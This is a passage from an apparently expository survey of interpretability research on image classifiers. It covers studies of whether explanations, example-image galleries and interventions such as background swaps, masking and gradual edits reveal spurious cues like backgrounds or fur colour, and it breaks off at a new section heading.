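People might miss a flaw because the explanation contains no trace of it, or because they can't see the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a second classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether the network being explained is flawed.

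The researchers used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes and planted one of three cues in the images: a small square, a vertical stripe, or noise across the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks. They then trained the second classifier to tell flawed networks from normal ones, using the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 60. Its accuracy on this test is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would give 50%.

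| Explanation | Simple shapes in 2D | Simple shapes in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

All three kinds of explanation contained some information about the flaw. On the 3D dataset, the classifier recognised flawed networks almost perfectly from heatmaps of images that had no cue and belonged to unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use to detect the flaw.

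Concepts did worst in five of the six comparisons. The method assigned each image a few concept values, which can carry much less information than a heatmap with a number for every pixel. The concept method worked best when the image contained the cue. For images from unaffected classes that lacked the cue, accuracy was only 56–65%. Concept values are quite different from ConceptExplainer's galleries, so these figures don't measure how much information a gallery contains.

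Cardozo and colleagues present their results as evidence that explanations can reveal *unknown* spurious cues. The cue was unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the same flaw and 70 without it. A person who opens ConceptExplainer has one network and no labelled examples of flawed ones. The experiment shows that information about the flaw exists, but not that anyone could extract it without already knowing what kind of flaw to expect.

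Their criticism of Adebayo and colleagues' measurements is stronger. They built an ideal heatmap that always pointed to the cue in a flawed network, and a useless one made of random noise. The cause-for-concern measure gave them almost the same similarity, 0.991 and 0.996. The second classifier separated them easily, with accuracies of 82% for the ideal heatmap and 51% for the noise. This weakens Adebayo and colleagues' numerical results for heatmaps, but their study of 200 people does not depend on this measure.

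### Marking concepts for removal

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, tested whether people's judgements of concepts could help repair a flawed classifier. They used *concept bottleneck models*, which calculate a set of concept scores and then choose a label from those scores alone. Deleting a concept therefore removes its direct influence on the label.

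One task was to separate waterbirds from landbirds in photos where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The other was to separate cats from dogs, with indoor or outdoor settings as the spurious cue. Six computer science graduate students reviewed two kinds of model for each task. The first kind represented concepts as image patches. Students saw the ten patches that activated each concept most strongly and could also view three whole photos. The second kind represented concepts as words, such as "harbor" or "hooked seabird beak".

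The students knew what to look for because their instructions explained shortcut learning, using the example of a classifier that associates snow with wolves, and told them to mark concepts that did not focus on the object. For the models with verbal concepts, the instructions also said that the list included some potentially spurious candidates.

Students who reviewed the same patches agreed on 97.9% of them for birds and 82.4% for cats and dogs. With verbal concepts, agreement fell to 51.4% and 44.8%. Pictures may be easier to judge in this task, since a patch of bamboo clearly shows no bird. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Enouen and Galhotra did not report how many spurious concepts the students missed.

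Instead, they measured the effect of acting on the students' marks. The table shows *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and background the model handles worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Model and task | Original | Marked concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then targeted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
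| Patches, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Words, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removing the marked patches helped only slightly, and removing the marked words made the models worse. Some models had relied so heavily on the background that they had few useful concepts left. The remaining concepts could also contain some of the same information as the deleted ones, and ordinary retraining on the same biased photos let the model learn new background concepts.

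The targeted method uses the marks to change the training data. It gives more weight to unusual combinations, such as a waterbird on land, and adds pieces of the marked backgrounds to typical photos. Accuracy improved in all four cases, so the students' marks contained useful information. The size of the gain is uncertain, particularly for birds with verbal concepts, where the standard deviation was 16 percentage points. After targeted retraining, the patch model for birds still scored only 79.4% on its worst group, compared with 93.7% on average, so retraining reduced the flaw but did not remove it.

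When GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, replaced the students and judged the verbal concepts from their names alone, worst-group accuracy after targeted retraining was 58.3% for birds and 87.5% for cats and dogs, similar to the results with students. The benefit of feedback on word lists therefore doesn't depend on a person looking at images. Enouen and Galhotra did not try automatic feedback on patches or compare their students with people who had received no explanation of shortcuts.

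### Why the results differ

The studies with people gave participants different amounts of help, which partly explains why some look encouraging and others don't.

| Study | People | What they knew | Their task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 | One group had a warning about spurious cues; the other did not | Rate classifiers for deployment |
| Sixt and colleagues | 240 | A list of properties that might matter | Judge whether each property is relevant |
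| Colin and colleagues, husky task | 242 | Probably that the AI made mistakes, but not why | Predict its answers |
| Enouen and Galhotra | 6 | What shortcuts are, with snow as an example | Mark spurious concepts |

A flaw is much easier to find when its cue is easy to see. Snow fills much of a photo and has an obvious name, so a few crops of it can suggest the right explanation. A hospital tag is small enough for segmentation to miss, and a blurred background may look like ordinary photography. Such cues can still be found. Dreyer and colleagues identified a network that relied on blur to recognise Windsor ties, but they were examining a feature that responded specifically to blur.

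A user of TCAV needs prior knowledge to supply the right concept, and a viewer of discovered concepts needs it to recognise a suspicious one. The graduate students had a rule that anything outside the animal was suspect. This rule works for birds on water, but it would miss a bias in the animal's colour, as in Sixt and colleagues' study, because colour is part of the animal. The husky task shows that people can sometimes identify a flaw without being told what it is, provided they know they are looking for an explanation of odd behaviour.

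The husky task also gave participants unusually good evidence. Half of the network's answers were wrong, so participants repeatedly saw photos in which the animal suggested one answer and the background the other. In the earlier example of two zebra classifiers, only two images in 100 separated stripes from savannah. A person browsing an accurate classifier has similarly little evidence, because the cue and the category nearly always appear together and mistakes are rare.

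A viewer can improve these odds by starting with the confident mistakes at the right of ConceptExplainer's instance matrix and checking that their labels are correct. This will turn up more images in which the cue doesn't match the category.

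## Experiments on how people read sets of example images

Viewers can misread even the most informative images. Researchers have tested how well people interpret sets of example images on a range of tasks. People are very good at naming the class but much worse at judging whether the model relies on sensible features.

### Guessing a class from its pictures

The simplest test is to show people the pictures that a classifier associates with a class and ask which class it is. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) did this with 15 people in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*. They compared two classifiers, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match parts of a new image against stored patches from training images. These patches are also called prototypes, but unlike the prototypes in PCX, they are part of the classifier itself. ProtoPNet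 has ten for each class. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree shared by all classes, so the pictures for one class are those along the path that leads to it.

People choosing among ten classes guessed the right one 98% of the time from ProtoPNet's pictures and 55% of the time from ProtoTree's. The classifiers were much closer in accuracy, at 97.0% and 91.8%. ProtoTree's pictures were harder to guess from because the first few on each path are general and have little to do with the final class. For example, the researchers thought its pictures for "snowmobile" suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow.

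A score of 98% does not show that people understood ProtoPNet, because one clear picture is enough to guess a class. Some of ProtoPNet's snowmobile prototypes show the whole vehicle, some show only background, and several show skis. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues checked which parts of new images matched a ski prototype, they found wheels, tracks and entire snowmobiles. A viewer could therefore guess "snowmobile" correctly from the skis but wrongly conclude that the model looks for skis. Participants rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's individual prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as fully useful for identifying the class.

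A second test measures whether people can learn a group of images from examples, without requiring them to name anything. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020), participants saw ten random images from a group, then chose which of two new images belonged to it. Guessing would score 50%. For 20 ImageNet classes, participants were right 99.0% of the time.

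When Laina and colleagues replaced the ten example images with only the name of the class, people still chose correctly 95.6% of the time, so they already had most of the knowledge they needed for the task rather than getting it from the pictures.

Laina and colleagues designed the test mainly for groups without names. They took two networks trained without labels and sorted each network's representations of ImageNet images into 3,000 clusters. People averaged above 93% on all but the most mixed clusters, including many that didn't correspond to any ImageNet class. For example, one cluster contained close-up portraits of snow leopards, and another showed the whole animal.

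Scores fell to between 55% and 75% when the wrong image came from the most similar cluster instead of a random one. People had learned roughly what a cluster looked like, but often not how it differed from similar clusters. In some cases there may have been no real difference to learn, because using 3,000 clusters probably split some natural groups in two. The researchers did not try this harder test on ImageNet's own classes, so the 99.0% shows only that people can tell a class from random alternatives, which they can do with a single cue. For example, they can tell a zebra from a teapot by looking for stripes, legs or grass.

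The guessing game is useful for measuring whether a set of pictures suggests a class name, and the learnability test for measuring whether a group has a common appearance that people can learn. ConceptExplainer's participants, who tabbed through images to form a rough idea of a class, would probably have done well on both. But people can recognise a class from its examples without knowing how the model decides. The ImageNet version of the learnability test did not even involve a model, since people had assigned the labels. The savannah classifier from the earlier example would easily pass the guessing game, because its representative images show zebras and everyone would guess "zebra".

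### The forced-choice test and its flaw

To learn how a model decides, a viewer has to work out what its parts respond to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could do this for individual feature maps in GoogleNet. A feature map is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated a feature map, and the other showed nine that activated it least. Two new photos appeared in the middle, one of each kind, and participants had to pick the one that would strongly activate the feature map.

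People chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were real photos and 82% when they were synthetic images designed to produce extreme activations. Without examples, they chose correctly close to 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. These results seem encouraging for browsing, which uses real photos and is often done by laypeople.

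In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Participants' accuracy with real photos was around 80% for all nine, and the newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogleNet.

They then made the task harder for two of the networks by keeping the same examples but taking the two new photos from slightly less extreme positions, starting with the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were real photos and almost to chance when they were synthetic. It fell further as the new photos became more ordinary. People who have studied a unit's strongest examples can therefore recognise other extreme cases, but are much worse at predicting its response to the images a classifier usually encounters.

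Even the original scores were too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, pointed out that people can answer by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. If the weakly activating images show corn and one of the new photos also shows corn, the other photo must be the answer.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants). Both scores were clearly above chance, the 50% expected if the test measured only what people understood about the unit's preferred pattern.

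Colin and colleagues argue that this reverses an earlier ranking, because ResNet-50 had originally scored higher but also had the higher baseline. Whether it does depends on how we adjust for the baseline. They subtracted it from the original score. Another common method calculates how much of the possible improvement people achieved, where *a* is the original accuracy and *b* is the baseline:

$$\text{Share of possible improvement} = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

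| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |
| Share of possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ViT-B/32 is ahead by the first method, and the two networks are practically tied by the second. The control experiment therefore shows that small differences between networks in this test mean little, but not which network is easier to understand. It only slightly weakens the main conclusion of Zimmermann and colleagues, who had found that most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant.

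Participants also did better with real photos than with synthetic images when they had no weakly activating examples to use for elimination. In some trials of their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed only strongly activating examples. With a single example, participants scored 73% with a real photo and 64% with a synthetic image. The 92% figure is a less reliable measure of understanding because it comes from trials that showed both strongly and weakly activating examples. Three participants said the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions.

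Elimination is a reasonable way to learn about a feature, and a tool that shows weak examples may well help its users. But researchers make a mistake if they treat the resulting score as proof that people know what the feature detects.

A different version of the test comes closer to measuring what matters in a browsing check, which is the part of the image the network is using. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photo that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, one with a plain square placed where it reduced the activation most and one with the square where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit strongly.

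Without any examples, people were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they assumed that the main object in the photo mattered. With nine examples of what activated the unit, they were right 66% to 68% of the time, depending on the kind of example. The improvement was this small even though the researchers had chosen the two most different positions for the square. Someone who has looked at nine zebra photos may likewise have learned little about whether a unit responds to the stripes, the legs or the grass.

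### Pointing, naming and confidence

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks in which people couldn't use elimination. They used these tasks to study six vision transformers. Two were trained on ImageNet's labels, and four were "foundation models", which are trained on much larger image collections and serve as the basis for many applications. For each of 559 images, they extracted features with sparse autoencoders and selected the three that mattered most to each model's prediction. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine top-activating photos, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active.

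The first task measured *localizability*, or whether people could predict where a feature would be active. They saw a new photo and clicked on the place where they expected to find the feature. The researchers then compared the click with a heatmap of the feature's actual activity:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

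Here *p* is the share of the image with lower values than the clicked spot, and *p* with the subscript *μ* is the same share for a spot of average value. Clicking on a spot of average value scores 0.5, and clicking on the spot with the highest value scores 1. If the average value is higher than 60% of the image and the clicked spot's value is higher than 90% of it, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 / 0.4), or about 0.88.

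The second task measured *semanticity*, or whether people could say what a feature represented. Participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for *plausibility*, meaning how well they matched the most active parts of the top photos according to CLIP, and for *agreement*, meaning how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The results come from about 13,400 answers by 377 people.

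| Model | Type | Localizability (out of 100) | Plausibility (chance is 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
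| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although the model ranked last for localizability and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Its lead in confidence was small, and six models are too few to measure the relationship between confidence and accuracy precisely. But confidence varied by only 0.3 points across models whose localizability ranged from 71 to 86, so a viewer's confidence is poor evidence that they have understood a row of images.

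The exact order of the models is less certain. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, SigLIP came last and DINOv2 second to last. Colin and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limitation of plausibility, which is that it compares a description with the pictures and doesn't directly test what the feature represents. If all the pictures show zebras on savannah, "striped animal" and "dry grassland" could both score well, even if the feature responds to only one of them.

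Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas were easier to interpret on both tasks, and this predicted localizability much better than classification accuracy did. When a feature is active across most of a picture, the viewer has to guess what those areas have in common. A heatmap that spreads over both the zebra and its surroundings is therefore a reason to be cautious about any name for the concept.

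Testing an interpretation thoroughly also takes far longer than forming one. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants named a sparse autoencoder feature from five top-activating images, then predicted how active it would be in each of 16 regions of ten images. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. At that rate, a page with ten concepts would take about two hours.

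### Rating a railway danger detector

Viewers who know what a model responds to still have to judge whether it should respond to that. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, studied this judgement with photos of people near railway tracks. In each trial, 33 participants saw a photo with a label attributed to an AI, "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and said whether the label was correct. They then saw five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had detected in the photo, and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. There was no real AI, and Müller assembled the snippets by hand to control how they differed from the photo.

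The table describes the five kinds of set for a photo of someone walking on the tracks. The ratings are averages over this and five other situations.

| Kind of set | What the five snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking in various places, on and off the tracks | 39.9 |
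| Irrelevant | People with similar clothes, such as blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants rated generalisations eight points lower than exact matches, and no better than sets that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected generalisations to do just as well as exact matches, because an AI that groups together everyone on the tracks, whatever they are doing, seems to have learned why the situation is dangerous.

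Participants may not have paid attention to the actions, which they mentioned in only 37% of their labels for the generalisations. They may also have thought they were supposed to judge how similar the snippets were to the photo. When they commented on variety within a set, they mostly complained that there was too much, and none said that a set matched too precisely. The exact matches may also have varied enough already, since they showed different people in different places. It is also debatable whether participants were wrong, because what someone is doing on the tracks can affect how much danger they are in.

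The irrelevant sets are the most informative for a browsing check, because they resemble the sets that a model relying on a spurious cue would produce. All five snippets in each set shared a surface feature, such as red clothing. Participants gave these sets the lowest ratings, so they could tell that something was wrong, but they mentioned a surface feature in only 42% of their labels. Some just wrote "person" or "man". Müller had asked for only a word or a short phrase, so some participants may have noticed the shared feature and left it out.

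The verdict also strongly affected the ratings. When participants agreed with it, even irrelevant sets averaged 44 if the verdict was "dangerous" and 51 if it was "not dangerous". When they disagreed, exact matches averaged only 41 and 33, respectively. Müller had told participants that they could take the verdict into account, so this wasn't a mistake. But someone looking at a row of correct predictions in ConceptExplainer could similarly credit the model for its answers while believing that they are judging its concepts.

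### When the background repeats

The sets in that experiment varied in features that could plausibly affect danger. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, also varied the background, which clearly didn't affect danger. They took all their photos at a railway testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only superficially. In 128 trials, 59 participants saw a photo, a simulated verdict and five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. Each of four features matched the photo in either all five images or only two or three.

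The AI presumably responds to features that the five images share and ignores features that vary among them. An ideal viewer would therefore want the person's distance from the tracks to stay the same and the background to vary.

| Feature | Average rating when it stayed the same | Average rating when it varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
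| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants responded sensibly to the relevant features, lowering their ratings most when the distance varied. Whether the background was repeated or varied made no statistically significant difference to their ratings. Müller and Klausing then looked at each person separately to check whether opposite preferences had cancelled out. For 40 of the 59 participants, the ratings for the two backgrounds were less than five points apart. Another 14 preferred the repeated background, and only five preferred the varied one, which an ideal viewer would prefer.

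An instruction video had warned these participants that images could be too similar, which would raise doubts about whether the AI could recognise other situations. Some of them still rated the AI higher for repeating the background in certain cases. This preference was clearest when the action stayed the same but the distance and direction varied. An AI that repeats the background but not the features that determine danger behaves like one that has learned a shortcut, yet participants rated it higher than one that repeated neither.

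Müller and Klausing suggest that people answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They had to decide whether the AI was using the background, but they may have asked themselves whether the background matters to danger, decided that it doesn't, and stopped paying attention to it. This is harmless for relevant features, because both questions lead to the same rating, but it makes people ignore the spurious cues they should be looking for.

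The explanation fits an earlier experiment by Müller, in which people judged an AI that only detected persons. They rated it lower for missing someone in danger, although they knew it could not assess danger. But Müller and Klausing did not ask participants for their reasons, and the paper mentions other possible explanations. People may have wanted the AI to get at least something right, or may have found it easier to compare distances and directions when the background stayed the same.

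It is uncertain how far these results apply to real tools. The participants were novices, whereas experienced train drivers pay more attention to what people near the tracks are doing and thinking. The images were also much tidier than a real gallery. Müller and Klausing expect real cases to be harder because the repetition would be less obvious. For instance, the images might all come from rural areas or show sunny weather without repeating a scene. Repetition is also weaker evidence in a real gallery because, as with the two zebra classifiers, almost every photo may contain a cue that the model doesn't use.

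The husky experiment by Colin, Fel and colleagues showed that people can notice backgrounds when the task requires it. Its participants had wrong answers to explain, while the railway participants only had to give a rating. This difference suggests that, as a precaution, viewers could first list everything the images have in common, even what seems unimportant, and only then consider which items belong to the category. None of these studies tested this precaution. For the zebra class, the list would include savannah and dry grass as well as stripes, and the viewer could vary each of these in a new picture.

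## Testing an impression on new and altered images

A person who has browsed a class can test their impression by using it to predict how the network will handle pictures they haven't seen, then running the network on those pictures. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, collected 180 impressions of where a network fails. Of the 136 they could test, about half were wrong.

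### Checking hypotheses on more photos

The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. They examined a ResNet-18, a small 18-layer network, trained to detect objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli in everyday photos. Each participant worked through 12 groups of 20 photos. All the photos in a group showed the same object, and red borders marked the ones where the network had missed it. Participants also saw 40 random photos of the object for context, then described the kind of photo on which they thought the network did badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

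Some groups were random samples of the network's errors. The others came from Domino and PlaneSpot, two algorithms that search for clusters of similar images containing many errors.

To test a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find photos that fitted the description, and confirmed up to 40 of them by hand. They then calculated how much worse the network did on these photos than on photos of the object in general:

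$$\text{Gap} = \text{accuracy on the object} - \text{accuracy on photos that fit the hypothesis}$$

They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. For example, if a network detects 70% of all trains but only 45% of trains in snow, the gap is 25 points, so the hypothesis "it misses trains in snow" is correct. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they couldn't find at least 15 matching photos. Of the rest, 51% were correct.

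| Source of the 20 photos | Correct hypotheses | Average number of photos that fitted the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. But the last column shows that browsing can mislead, because participants' hypotheses fitted PlaneSpot's groups as well as Domino's, yet those about PlaneSpot's groups were wrong more often. Across both algorithms, the number of photos that fitted a hypothesis was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

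Every image a viewer sees can fit a hypothesis that is wrong. Suppose a network misses 30% of trains in any weather, and 200 photos show trains in snow. It will miss about 60 of these, and an algorithm that looks for similar errors could show the viewer 20 of them. All 20 would suggest that the network fails on trains in snow, although snow makes no difference. To discover this, the viewer would also need to see the 140 or so snowy trains that the network detected. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection misled their participants. They propose tools that retrieve examples that contradict a user's hypothesis, whereas most existing tools look for more examples like the ones that suggested it.

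People also interpreted the same photos differently. Three participants saw each group. Among the groups that the algorithms had chosen, all three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% and three different descriptions for 30%. More than one description of a group can be correct, but a team that relies on a single viewer may never test the best description.

This study was about groups of errors, so its 51% does not measure how often people correctly judge what a network has learned. The selection problem also applies to those judgments, because a gallery of confident, correct predictions leaves out the striped zebras that the network missed.

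### Replacing the background

New photos can refute a hypothesis, but they differ from the old ones in many ways at once. For example, trains in snow may also be farther away or badly lit. An intervention is meant to avoid this by changing only one thing.

To test whether a classifier relies on the background, researchers usually cut out the object and paste it onto a different one. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, vehicles and insects. They pasted each object onto a background from another photo of the same group, or onto one from a random group. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with random-group backgrounds than with same-group ones.

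The same-group backgrounds were an important control because cutting and pasting can itself lower a network's accuracy. One network classified 96.2% of the original photos correctly, 82.3% of objects on same-group backgrounds and 76.3% of objects on random ones. Only six points of the drop from the original photos to random backgrounds came from changing the kind of background, but without the control all of the roughly 20 points would have seemed to.

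These networks are now old, but Bersch and colleagues found the decline in current ones too. It remained after they statistically controlled for the pasted object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges around it. The curve changed when they ranked backgrounds using WordNet, a database of relationships between words, instead of by how differently classifiers represent the two classes. With some backgrounds, more often human settings than natural ones, accuracy rose as the object became less related. Results from a few backgrounds that the tester considers unrelated may therefore be unrepresentative.

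Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, controlled for pasting more strictly by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings. Li excluded a classifier from the main tests if this changed its number of correct answers by more than eight out of 800. On one set of photos, six of 20 classifiers failed this check.

In Li's results, reliance on the background also varies widely between classes. On average, 20 classifiers were 51 points less accurate on aeroplanes pasted over buildings than on aeroplanes over plain grey, but only four points less accurate on aeroplanes over clouds. For dogs, none of the eight backgrounds changed accuracy by more than about two points. A network's average reliance on backgrounds is therefore a poor guide to how it handles a particular class, such as zebras.

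Li then looked for the hardest way to pair eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background. Li used half of a pool of 40 classifiers to find the worst of the 40,320 possible pairings, then tested it on classifiers from the other half. On the photos used for the search, this pairing reduced accuracy by 7.4 points compared with random pairings. But the worst of 40,320 pairings will look bad partly by chance. After allowing for the search, Li could be confident only of a drop of at least 1.3 points, which was below the three-point minimum set in advance. On new photos, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, and the lower bound on the drop was 4.2 points, which was above the minimum.

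Someone who browses dozens of images remembers the most striking pattern, so they should test it on images that played no part in suggesting it. A single dramatic failure is also weak evidence of a general tendency. When Xiao and colleagues tried many backgrounds, they found at least one that changed the network's prediction to the background's class for 87.5% of objects.

### Removing the object

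The opposite test keeps the background and removes the object. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) reports a simple version of this test, in which networks classify small, mostly background patches of images from farming datasets. On one dataset, accuracy was 70.2% on the patches and 93.4% on whole images. On a sugarcane dataset, accuracy on the patches was 16.9%, compared with 9.1% for random guessing. Some patches may still contain part of the plant, so these figures could overstate how well the networks classify from background alone.

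Blacking out the object completely creates a different problem. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), which is about identifying individual jaguars, points out that a black, jaguar-shaped hole still reveals the animal's pose and how the camera framed it, so the paper fills the hole with generated background. A mask can also change how a network labels the patches around it. In one picture from *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), the spider had already been painted out, and a network correctly labelled the remaining patches "spider web". When the researchers masked the spider's former position, the network labelled the surrounding patches "garden spider" instead. This was a single image, but a tester who saw only the masked version could have concluded that the web was enough to trigger "garden spider".

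### Changing one property gradually

Swapping the background leaves the animal itself unchanged, so it can't test whether a network relies on the animal's colour. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, used an image editor that follows written instructions, with a setting for how strongly to apply them. They could raise this setting in steps to darken an animal's fur, recording the network's output at each step.

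Penzel and Denzler used new and altered photos to test three networks trained to tell cats from dogs. One had learned from ordinary photos, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. The second network classified 93.9% of new photos correctly when the cats were dark and the dogs light, but only 45.8% when the colours were reversed. Darkening a dog's fur in one photo changed the answers of both biased networks but not the unbiased one. Darkening the background changed none of their answers. In the average results for ten photos of cats, the biased networks' answers also switched with fur colour.

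Penzel and Denzler summarise the effect with a score, the average size of the change in the network's output from one step to the next:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \left| \nabla_x F(I_x) \right|$$

Here *x* is the strength of the edit, *I*ₓ is the edited image, *F* is the network's output and *n* is the number of steps. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

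| Network trained on | Score for fur colour | Did the answer change? | Score for background brightness | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

The scores correctly show that fur colour matters more than background brightness, but they barely distinguish the unbiased network from the biased ones, the distinction a tester would care about most. All six effects were statistically significant, even the tiny ones. The tester therefore needs to look at the whole curve, and especially at whether the predicted class changes.

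The gradual approach can reveal effects that a before-and-after comparison would miss. Penzel and Denzler give the hypothetical example of a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. A network that estimates age might give a higher estimate for grey hair and then a lower one for white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white could suggest that hair colour has no effect.

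The method has two main weaknesses. As with TCAV, the tester has to name the property in advance. The editor can also fail, or change something else along with the fur, such as its texture, so someone has to inspect the edited pictures. With small objects, testers can avoid editing by taking new photographs. To test the effect of orientation on CLIP, Penzel and Denzler photographed toy animals on a turntable. CLIP matched the toys to the correct names best when the photographs showed them from the side.

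### Turning a feature up or down

Researchers can also intervene on the network's activations. Gu and colleagues adjust one sparse autoencoder feature at a time and turn the altered activations back into a picture. For each selected patch of the image, they calculate:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z\, w$$

The patch's original activations are *h*, and its altered activations are *h′*. The feature has activation *z* and direction *w*, and the researcher chooses *γ*. A *γ* of 0 removes the feature's contribution, 1 leaves the patch unchanged, and 2 doubles the contribution. A separate network then reconstructs the whole image.

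Changing a feature and reconstructing the image can separate properties that always appear together in a gallery. The top-activating images for one feature showed birds with pale tails, but the feature could instead have represented the tail's pose or prominence, or whether the bird was flying. When Gu and colleagues increased the feature, the tail in the reconstruction turned whiter.

In one test, an AI model predicts which of two images activates a feature more. Adding reconstructions improved its accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, even though it already had examples of high and low activation. The gains were small. For DINOv3 on bird photos, for example, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.8%. The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%.

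The intervention is also less precise than the formula suggests. When Gu and colleagues ran the reconstructed images through the network again, features of individual patches had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. For features of the summary that the network builds from all the patches, they adjusted many patch features together, and the figure was 87.0%. Some pictures may therefore show side effects or flaws in the reconstruction instead of the feature's meaning.

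The blank-image method that Ferrando and colleagues used to describe features avoids both reconstruction and distracting scenery, but its descriptions were worse on most measures than those based on top-activating images. In one test, they generated pictures from each description and measured how often a generated picture activated the feature more than a random photo. For Gemma 3, this happened 67.5% of the time with the blank-image method, up to 79.1% with top-activating images, and up to 83.8% with the two combined.

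Both methods help people name a feature. To find out whether the classifier uses it to recognise zebras, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

### Searching for spurious cues automatically

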